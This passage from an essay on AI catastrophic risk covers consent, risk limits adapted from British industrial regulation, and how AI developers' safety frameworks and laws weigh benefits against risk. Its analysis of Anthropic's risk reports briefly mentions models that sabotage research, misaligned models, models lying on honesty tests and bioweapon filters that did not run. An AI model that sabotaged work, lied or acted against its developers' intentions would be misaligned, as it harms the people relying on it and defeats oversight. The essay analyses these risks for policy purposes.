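In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who approaches an opening bridge and asks the family in the back whether to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then about to decide whether to release GPT-5. The driver at least asked the passengers, while Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives might be at stake. Häggström adds that Altman, unlike the driver, did not know the odds.

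The comparison with a driver who jumps a bridge to save the family five minutes makes the value of consent look clearer than it is, because the risk far outweighs the time saved. For someone with 40 years left, a 1% risk of death takes away 146 days of expected life, about 42,000 times the five minutes gained. The family would refuse for that reason alone. The case is harder if the driver jumps without asking because a passenger urgently needs a hospital and the jump improves everyone's chances. Many people would still want the driver to ask if there was time, and AI developers have time to ask.

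Häggström doubts that medicine's standard of informed consent can apply to whole societies. Giving every person a veto would stop technological progress, but without one, some people would bear risks they had refused. A universal veto would also be as paralyzing as the strong precautionary principle, since patients could use it to block a delay in AI development.

Some philosophers ask instead what people *would* agree to if they had to choose society's rules without knowing who they would be. This mostly shifts the disagreement to what those people would choose. John Rawls thought they would protect the worst-off position. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximize expected utility, which brings hypothetical consent close to adding up everyone's expected gains and losses.

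Häggström concludes that developers need "democratically legitimate collective consent". That would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed, and in his view neither condition was met in 2025. He also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter". Aaronson puts his own at 2% because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately, because the risks accumulate.

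Opinion surveys show some of what Americans want, but much less about how much risk they would accept. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) came closest to asking whether the benefits of AI could outweigh its risks. Its survey asked whether it would be wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits, and 49.5% disagreed. The university describes a slight overall preference for pursuing the benefits. The question was about AI in general, so people could disagree with the statement and still oppose superintelligence.

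The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. These results don't show what voters would give up to get an off switch. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, reports that Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI. Two-thirds of the adults it surveyed thought that advanced AI developed without proper safeguards was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity", with "likely" meaning a chance of at least 61%. But someone who wants regulation may accept a small risk for a large benefit, while someone who wants prohibition probably wouldn't.

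*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between May 29 and June 3. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some of the 27% may not have meant their answer literally, or may have thought politicians could do nothing about the risk. In either case, a candidate who won an election that year could hardly claim that voters had approved a particular level of AI risk.

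Elected governments can provide a better basis for consent than the public's silence. People accept airports and power stations they voted against, partly because they had a say, can vote the government out and benefit from other decisions. A legislature can't vote on every new AI model, but it could set a maximum risk in advance and have a regulator apply it.

Even a unanimous American vote would leave out about 96% of the people at risk. A treaty would cover more of them, but many of the governments signing it would not be democracies, and children and future generations would have no vote in any country. National approval and a fair share of the benefits might be enough for a single model that its developer can withdraw, but one country's agreement seems plainly inadequate for superintelligence, which may be impossible to withdraw.

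## Setting a risk limit before counting benefits

A legislature that set a maximum risk for AI in advance would weigh benefits against risks only when the risk was below that limit, as regulators of factories, power stations and aircraft have done for decades. Their limits cover accidents that kill between one person and a few thousand, so it is unclear what the limit should be for an accident that could kill everyone.

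### The British three-band scheme

The best-known scheme, which sorts risks into three bands, comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE first set it out in 1988 for nuclear power stations, and *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* applied it to hazards in general in 2001. In the top band, a risk is unacceptable "whatever the level of benefits", and the operator must reduce it or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue. In the middle band, people tolerate the risk for the sake of benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided the operator keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable". In the bottom band, the risk is broadly acceptable, and the regulator rarely asks the operator to reduce it further.

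In the middle band, an operator has to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, covered major chemical sites. It valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggestion that costs could be up to ten times the benefit. At that ratio, a site just below the top band might have to spend £16.5 million for each death it expected to prevent. The regulator therefore weighs costs against benefits only below the limit, and with a deliberate bias towards safety.

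The table combines HSE's figures with others from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which looks at how other industries set limits and then proposes limits for the most capable AI models.

| Harm | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a given worker (UK) | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Death of a given member of the public, including from a nuclear plant (UK) | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
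| Accident killing 50 or more at one industrial site (UK) | 1 in 5,000 a year | No figure |
| 1,000 deaths from transporting dangerous substances (UK) | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| 1,000 deaths from a fixed installation or tunnel (Switzerland) | 1 in a billion a year | 1 in 100 billion a year |
| 1,000 deaths from a nuclear plant (Netherlands) | 1 in a billion a year | No figure |
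| Failure that stops an aircraft flying on and landing safely (US) | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | No figure |

British and Swiss regulators differ by a factor of 100,000 on how often they would tolerate an accident that kills 1,000 people. The unit of time also affects how strict a limit sounds. A risk of one in a billion per hour is about 1 in 114,000 per year for a machine that runs all year.

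The limits for individuals seldom make a difference in practice. HSE reports that even in farming and forestry, about 1 in 13,000 workers died each year, far below the 1 in 1,000 limit. It has banned very few activities, including the manufacture of a potent carcinogen that was too hard to contain. British experience shows that industries can operate under a limit, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a limit blocks something very valuable.

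### Extending the limit to everyone

The limit of 1 in 5,000 for accidents that kill 50 or more comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived close to large industrial installations. Parliament discussed the danger, and ministers decided that, after improvements, it was just tolerable. One such accident every 5,000 years, with 50 deaths, amounts to 0.01 deaths a year. If the tolerated frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, this product stays the same, and the limit for an accident that kills *N* people is

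0.01/*N* a year

HSE's guidance for chemical sites also assumes that the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths. For 8.2 billion deaths, the limit is about 1.2 in a trillion a year, or one extinction every 820 billion years. If the medical model's 1 in 1,000 risk fell within a single year, it would be about 800 million times this limit.

This calculation extends the method far beyond its evidence. It starts from one political decision about one industrial area and multiplies the number of deaths by 164 million. HSE warns that the figure applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the limit should tighten in proportion to the number of deaths. The Dutch nuclear limit becomes a hundred times stricter whenever the number of deaths rises tenfold. Extended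 to the whole world, it would be about 1.5 in 10²³ a year, some 80 billion times stricter than the British result, and no record of accidents could show which is right.

Someone who refuses to extrapolate can still use the limit for individuals. Extinction would kill every member of the public, so a yearly extinction risk above 1 in 10,000 would exceed that limit for everyone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, which averages about 1 in 2,600 a year and places AI as a whole in the unacceptable band. Superforecasters put it at 0.38%, which averages about 1 in 20,000 a year and is below the limit.

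But a limit of 1 in 10,000 is surely too lax for extinction, since HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people is 1 in 5,000. A sensible limit probably lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a trillion a year. Industrial practice can't narrow that range much, so a government would have to choose a number or decide that none is appropriate. HSE believes that society rejects some risks because "the consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood", which means that no benefit could offset them.

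### Two small risks to the whole world

Scientists have twice had to judge a tiny risk to everyone. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to start nuclear fusion in its nitrogen and burn the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb's design, discussed this with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton as saying it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

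The physicists compared the energy that fusion would release with the energy that hot air would lose as radiation. If the losses are always greater, the reaction dies out. Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's first calculation and "didn't believe it from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Teller and two colleagues later found that the losses were greater even under assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Their written report dates from 1946, a year after the first test. In it, they still called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

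Compton would not trade even the defeat of the Nazis for a real chance of extinction. The work continued because the physicists believed the disaster could not happen, so they never had to decide how much risk victory was worth. Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, later wrote that the physicists had put the odds of catastrophe at three in a million before the test, though the 1946 report gives no probability. With about 2.3 billion people alive, those odds would mean about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war killed on an average day. Someone who weighed expected deaths against expected benefits would have gone ahead without much hesitation. The extrapolated limit would have forbidden the test, because the risk was nearly 700,000 times higher than it allowed. Ellsberg also found no evidence that the scientists raised the risk with civilian officials.

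Particle colliders offer smaller benefits, mostly knowledge about matter. Brookhaven National Laboratory, which built the American collider, commissioned a safety review in 1999, and CERN later assessed its own machine. Physicists wrote these reviews for the laboratories that wanted to run the experiments. They argued that the danger was negligible and did not try to show that the knowledge was worth a risk.

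The early bound on the risk from the American collider was 2 in a billion a year. With six billion people alive, that allowed up to 12 expected deaths a year, 1,200 times the 0.01 implied by the Canvey Island limit. Few people would approve a physics experiment they expected to kill 12 people a year. The later bound of less than one in a trillion a year would just satisfy the extrapolated limit.

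These cases give little support to a developer that accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk for the sake of new drugs. In both, the people in charge went ahead because they thought physics practically ruled out the disaster, and AI developers have no comparable argument. The cases are also a poor model for such decisions because the people who judged the risk were close to those who wanted the results.

### Risk thresholds for AI

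AI developers mostly use *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Koessler and colleagues propose adding *risk thresholds*, which are limits on how likely a given harm may be. A risk threshold directly concerns what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. Tests of a model's abilities are more reliable, but they don't show whether the resulting risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to choose a risk threshold first, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to train or release.

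Suppose a regulator tolerates a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance that a model leads to a pandemic. The developer thinks that 20 people a year will seriously try to make a pathogen and that one in a hundred successful attempts would spread worldwide. The model stays within the limit if it adds no more than 1 in 20,000 to each person's chance of success, because

20 × 1/20,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

The developer can then look for a test that shows when a model gives that much help. If 200 people would try, the capability threshold should be ten times stricter. Because such figures are guesses, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not settle them.

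Koessler and colleagues would count benefits when someone defines the limit, but not when a developer applies it. A regulator that expected large benefits from medical AI could therefore set a higher limit for it. Maritime regulators have done something similar by estimating how much benefit aviation brings for each death it causes and applying the same ratio to ships. They used company revenue to measure benefit, which would work badly for AI because revenue leaves out much of the value of scientific advances. Koessler and colleagues also let a company keep a capability threshold that seems too lax if the capability brings substantial benefits. This is a serious weakness because it lets the company count the benefits again after the limit is set.

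Later work puts more emphasis on stating the limit openly. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that developers commit to a level of risk first and derive their warning signs and safeguards from it. It finds that no developer has done so, which leaves outsiders to infer each company's risk tolerance from its safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the developer promised to avoid "severe harm" without defining it.

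According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has decided what failure rate is acceptable for high-risk AI. The paper calls for public deliberation like the process behind aviation's one-in-a-billion failure limit, but notes that some uses of AI have no accident record to start from.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to developers setting the limits at all. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure risks and elected governments should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and some safety organizations of using an arms race and "speculative 'existential' risks" to justify looser standards. Their warning about who should choose the limit is fair, but it doesn't justify leaving extinction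 out of that limit.

A limit also has to specify which risks it covers. Koessler and colleagues would usually measure marginal risk for dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if the baseline keeps moving, the total risk can grow without anyone noticing. If each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the risk could be almost ten times as high after 24 releases. US rocket-launch regulators avoided a related problem by replacing separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast with one combined limit about equal to their sum. A government could similarly set one limit for all AI and divide it among developers.

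### Objections to a fixed limit

Any exact risk limit looks arbitrary. Nobody can explain why a regulator should consider the benefits at a risk of 1 in 10,000 but not at 1 in 9,000. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way and still save lives. But people who argue about speed limits disagree by perhaps a factor of two, whereas plausible limits on extinction risk differ by a factor of about 80 million.

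A fixed limit can also forbid a trade that everyone would want. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000, and a model has a 1 in 50,000 chance of killing everyone. Drugs it helps develop would prevent as many deaths as the world has in a month, and everyone would have an equal chance of benefiting. In expectation, the model would kill 164,000 people and save 5.1 million. Everyone's prospects would improve, but the regulator would have to reject the model.

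The British scheme allows for some cases like this, since HSE accepts that emergency services may briefly take intolerable risks to save lives. A similar exception for AI is easiest to defend when a model reduces the total risk of catastrophe, as in the earlier example of a model that cut the chance of a deadly pandemic from 1% to 0.8%. A limit based only on the danger the model added would leave the world less safe. It seems better to apply the limit to the change in total catastrophic risk, allowing like-for-like netting for this purpose only. Developers would then have a reason to exaggerate how many catastrophes their models prevent, so a regulator should demand the same standard of evidence for those claims as for claims of safety.

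Raising the limit whenever a model promises large benefits would allow more of the beneficial trades that a fixed limit rules out, but it would also bring back netting, where benefits are weighed against risks. Jones's tables of acceptable extinction risk are limits that rise with benefits in this way. A limit differs from netting only if someone sets it in advance for a whole class of models and does not reopen it when one developer has an impressive product.

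A limit set this way protects the public from inflated claims about benefits. Suppose the developer of the medical model says its drugs will prevent as many deaths as occur worldwide in 60 days, but the true figure is six days. A 1 in 1,000 risk carries 48 days' worth of expected deaths. Under full netting, the release goes ahead because the claimed benefit is larger, and the net expected loss is about seven million lives. Under a limit of 1 in 100,000, the expected deaths could never exceed half a day's worth, so a release that met the limit would be worthwhile even though the developer had overstated the benefits tenfold.

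The limit gives no such protection against understated risks. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that it gives companies a reason to underestimate risk, since a developer whose model carries a 1 in 1,000 risk could comply by reporting 1 in 200,000. They suggest that regulators check the estimates or make their own, and that different assessors estimate the likelihood of each step towards a disaster. Checking a disputed risk estimate is still easier than checking estimates of both risk and benefit, and the regulator can postpone debating benefits until the risk is low enough.

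Because estimates need to be checked, a limit can also be too low to be useful. Any safety argument may contain a mistake, so a developer would struggle to show that the risk is as low as 1 in a million, let alone 1 in a trillion. A limit of 1 in a trillion would in practice be a ban, and a government that wants a ban should propose and defend it openly.

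## How developers' frameworks and the law treat benefits

Developers set most of the limits on catastrophic AI risk themselves, in documents they call safety frameworks. Several governments now require such frameworks but let the companies decide most of what they contain. The most important recent change came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced a promise to keep risk below an acceptable level with a promise to explain whether the benefits justify the risk.

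### Anthropic's earlier promise

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". If Anthropic could not rule out that a model would significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, it had to apply specified stronger protections, called ASL-3. If those were not ready, it had to use an equally protective stopgap or, failing that, withdraw the model and offer a weaker one.

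This was a form of netting under a limit, although Anthropic never put a number on "acceptable". Anthropic had weighed the risks and benefits of frontier AI when it designed the standards, as Koessler and colleagues think a company should. If several stopgaps met the safety criteria, Anthropic would choose the one that disrupted its customers least, a rule similar to Steel's efficiency requirement.

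Anthropic also weighed some risks against benefits of the same kind. It justified strict protection against biological weapons partly by saying that it saw no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defence. It left open the possibility of weaker safeguards for cyberattacks because the same abilities might help defenders.

A footnote allowed a large exception. If a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small. If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

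### The risk-benefit determination

Version 3 started from the problem in that footnote. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic accepts that this has not happened yet. It also describes the old policy as applying "without regard to" what other developers did, which overlooks the footnote.

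The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models will not make users significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic expects to meet several of these recommendations but will not promise to follow them all if other developers don't.

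Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report includes a risk-benefit determination, in which the company explains "whether, and if so why," it believes the benefits justify the risks. Before making this determination, the company assesses the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards. It must acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if its own marginal risk is small, so it can't call a dangerous model safe just because a rival sells an equally dangerous one.

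Even if Anthropic concludes that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, it may still release a model, partly because its own marginal risk is low. It must then also publish how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', how that comparison affected its decision, what benefits come from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The benefits may include Anthropic's ability to contribute to safety research and policy, so the company can count its own influence as a reason to accept a risk to everyone.

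The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying the policy, normally approve the report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must also approve it. This adds scrutiny where the reasoning is most open to abuse, but the decision stays within Anthropic's own governance. The policy does not specify what happens if the company finds that the benefits do not justify the risks.

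The policy does contain some firmer commitments, which depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall safety, and delay as needed until it does |
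| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, with no promise to delay |

The two commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. The commitments also don't cover what may be the most likely situation, in which a rival is close behind and has weaker safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but does not promise to. In that case the policy amounts to full netting, because a large enough benefit could justify any level of risk.

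A limit also protects people less if the developer can change it as its models approach it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic (2026) reported on February 10 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Version 3 replaced version 2.2 two weeks later. Its threshold for automated research refers to the whole research staff, although a separate threshold covers sabotage by less capable models.

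In May, version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The February wording had covered models that could "significantly help" a team make weapons far more damaging than Covid-19. The May wording is stricter in that it includes weapons about as damaging as Covid-19, but it applies only if the model can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists such a team would otherwise need. Anthropic says the new wording better describes the threat. That may well be right, since early thresholds are often badly drafted. But the company published five versions of the policy in under five months, so its thresholds offer much less assurance than a limit that someone else sets in advance.

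### The February report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains the first determination. It rates the risk from automated research as very low, the risks from sabotage by AI models and from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new types of these weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty. It does not assign probabilities to these ratings.

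In this report, absolute risk means the risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. If ten developers, including Anthropic, each add an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, Anthropic's marginal risk is 1 in 10,000, but its absolute risk is about 1 in 1,000. Absolute risk is therefore a useful check on the argument that other developers will build the AI anyway.

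Anthropic groups the benefits into three categories. It puts extra effort into helpful uses of AI, for instance by giving nonprofits discounts of 70% to 75% and building research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days. It develops safety methods and makes them cheap enough for competitors to copy. It also informs the public and governments about what AI can do, and it supported California's AI safety law.

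The list barely mentions cures for disease or faster economic growth, which most people would put first, because Anthropic tries to count only what it adds beyond the rest of the industry. It therefore avoids the mistake of weighing its marginal risk against the whole benefit of AI. Most of the listed benefits are ways of making AI safer, so the determination comes closer to weighing risk reduced against risk added than the policy requires.

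In a two-sentence determination, Anthropic concludes that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company in a position to carry out "potentially beneficial activities". Anthropic gives no figures for the risks or the benefits. If "low" risk meant a 1 in a million chance of extinction, the expected loss would be 8,200 lives, about as many as die worldwide in 70 minutes. If it meant 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be 8.2 million. The benefits Anthropic lists might easily outweigh the smaller loss but fall far short of the larger one.

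Anthropic also makes this comparison for its position as a whole, asking whether the world is better off because it is a leading AI company. A company could pass this test comfortably and still release a model whose risks exceeded its benefits. The test would not show, for instance, that supplying the medical model only to vetted laboratories was better than full release. The policy does call for each important model to be assessed, but Anthropic may cover similar models in one assessment.

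The most serious gap concerns the race between developers. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be speeding up companies with weaker safeguards, which can train on its models' outputs, pick up its methods and attract investors impressed by its success. It doesn't know whether faster progress is good or bad overall. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states.

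Anthropic calls this a "meaningful" caveat but concludes that it passes anyway. The effect of competition could easily change that conclusion. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe this century, and Anthropic's safety work lowers it by a tenth of a percentage point. If competition from Anthropic raises the risk by two-tenths of a point, the company does more harm than good, even if every benefit it lists is real. Anthropic cannot keep those benefits without adding to the competition, because both come from being at the frontier.

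### The August report

In the next full report, published on August 14 and covering the period to July 15, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (models that act against people's intentions) from very low to low. It later attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products, and AI had made the company's research significantly faster, though not twice as fast.

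Anthropic again found that its development of AI passes a cost-benefit test. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi goes through the benefits the company listed this time, including its restricted release of Mythos Preview, its refusal to allow certain uses in surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for state safety laws, and its work on the character and welfare of its models. Neither report measures risks and benefits on a common scale, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the risk would have to rise to change the conclusion.

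The August report did include numbers on biological weapons. According to thezvi, Anthropic put the chance that a given well-resourced group would try to make a weapon much worse than Covid-19 at 1% to 10%. It put the chance of success at 1% to 10% per attempt, and the chance that a successful group's weapon would be used at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the top of each range (10% × 10% × 20%) gives a 1 in 500 chance for one group. Ten such groups would bring the chance to about 1 in 50 per decade, which Anthropic treats as a high estimate. thezvi thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release.

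Rough numbers like these would be enough to compare the risk with the benefits. A chance of 1 in 50 per decade is about 0.2% a year. If such an attack killed 200 million people, the expected loss would be 400,000 lives a year. If Anthropic's models made the attack a tenth more likely, they would account for 40,000 expected deaths a year. Anthropic would then have to argue that its work prevents at least that many deaths a year, a claim outsiders could examine. The death toll and the one-tenth increase are only illustrations, but Anthropic is better placed than anyone to replace them with estimates.

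Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic was keeping for internal use. Patients and customers get no direct benefit from such a model, but the public still bears the risk that thieves steal it or that it sabotages the company's research. Almost all of its benefits come from what Anthropic does with it, including building later models. The case for internal models therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that the world gains when Anthropic stays ahead.

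The report also revealed a failure in the safeguards that the earlier determination had relied on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on some contractors' conversations. thezvi adds that about 50,000 people were involved. Anthropic published its February rating for these weapons during that period. The contractors were rating the model's answers, so the additional danger was probably small, but Ord and colleagues warn about this kind of undetected error.

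### METR's review

In the February report's section on automated research, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, and that the risk from automated research in any field was therefore very low. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section and found that it did not adequately support this conclusion.

By then the model had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show its limits. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company's conclusion relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. Their opinions are evidence, since they used the model every day, but the sample was small and all of them worked for the company whose plans depended on the conclusion.

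METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. This supports publishing such assessments, because outsiders can find weak arguments and the company can fix them. However, METR's review covered only one section on risk, not the benefits. The current policy requires external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any time. The policy lists what reviewers must address, including the quality of the reasoning and the reasons for any redactions, but it does not list the benefits separately.

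### Other developers' frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, sets conditions only on risk. Before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For "Critical" capability, the safeguards must be in place during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership decides. Because the framework does not define "sufficiently", they could let a model's usefulness affect how much risk they accept.

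OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are tighter than Anthropic's because OpenAI can relax its requirements only after a rival has acted. Safeguards could still decline step by step if each company stays just ahead of the least careful one.

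The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses similar thresholds. When a model reaches one, an internal body must decide before general release whether the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The framework formally includes competition in this decision, but not benefits. Google DeepMind warns that its safeguards will protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones, and that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do.

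Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 is more open about considering benefits alongside risks, but it allows this only within two firm limits. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it could not mitigate the risk, and would not release one that gave significant help towards such an attack. The stricter limit, on development, depends on marginal risk, because a model does not "uniquely" enable an attack if a competitor's model would enable it too.

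xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 is unusual in containing numbers. The company aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests about dangerous subjects and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. These are limits on how a model behaves in tests, and nobody knows what chance of catastrophe they correspond to. A model that lies 40% of the time would meet the target for honesty, which hardly seems reassuring. xAI also planned to reserve some functions for trusted users, a way to keep part of the benefit at a lower risk.

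None of these companies rules out accepting a real risk of catastrophe if the benefits are large enough. Those that set limits on risk do not require a model below the limit to have any benefit. OpenAI, for example, could release a trivial product that carried a small risk of mass death, as long as its safeguards met the standard. It would be more cautious to also require that the benefits outweigh the risks. Anthropic's determination must at least include a reason for accepting the remaining risk.

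### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Under the code, a developer defines levels of risk in advance, mostly based on what a model can do, and explains which levels are acceptable. It may go ahead only if each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable with a margin for error. Otherwise, it must add safeguards or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.

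The code's acceptance criteria concern risk, and it makes no provision for offsetting an unacceptable risk with benefits. It is therefore the closest current legal equivalent to the top band of the British scheme. But HSE chose the British limits, whereas each AI developer proposes its own. The European Commission's AI Office can challenge a developer's choices, so how strict the limits are in practice depends largely on how demanding the office's officials are.

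California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets developers decide whether expected benefits justify a risk of catastrophe. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that one incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. They must also report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The law sets no maximum risk and does not mention weighing benefits, so a framework based on any of the four answers could comply.

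Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. This gives published promises some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that commits to keeping risk below 1 in 100,000 could be fined for missing that target, and it could avoid this by committing only to explain its judgment. Anthropic handles the legal definitions in separate compliance documents, so a poor risk-benefit determination might not break the law.

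The law's definition of catastrophic risk also includes a limited form of marginal risk. It excludes dangerous information that a model provides if similar information is publicly available from sources other than AI models. A developer can therefore argue that the information is already in a textbook, but not that a competitor's chatbot provides it too. This limit is sensible because without it, every developer could excuse its own model by pointing to the others.

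New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will also require developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. The version the state legislature first passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". American courts often judge whether a risk is unreasonable partly by how useful the activity is, so judges might have weighed a model's benefits against its risks. The final law dropped this ban and follows California's approach more closely.

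Three proposals in Congress would give the federal government more say in the decision. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models caused to third parties. None of the three had become law by early December.

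Giving officials the power to block dangerous models leaves open whether they may consider the models' benefits. A model's value to medicine could influence an official's decision about whether it is too dangerous to release, even if the statute never mentions that value. Liability would make developers weigh benefits too, since a developer that expected to pay for the harm it caused would release a model only if its revenue exceeded the expected cost. This works for moderate accidents but not for a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage.

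The table sets out how benefits enter each approach. The last column gives the closest of the four answers.

| Framework or law | May benefits offset risk? | Who decides | Closest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | When setting the standards | Company | Netting under a limit |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Yes | Company; board and trust must approve if marginal risk is central | Full netting, with limits in some situations |
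| OpenAI | No formal role | Company | A limit, without netting |
| Google DeepMind | No formal role | Company | A limit, without netting |
| Meta | Yes, below the limits | Company | Netting under a limit |
| xAI | No general rule | Company | Limits on behaviour in tests |
| EU code of practice | Not among the criteria | Company, under the AI Office's supervision | A limit, without netting |
| California and New York | The law leaves it open | Company | None |
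| Bills in Congress | Depends on the standard for blocking a model | Mostly government | Undecided |

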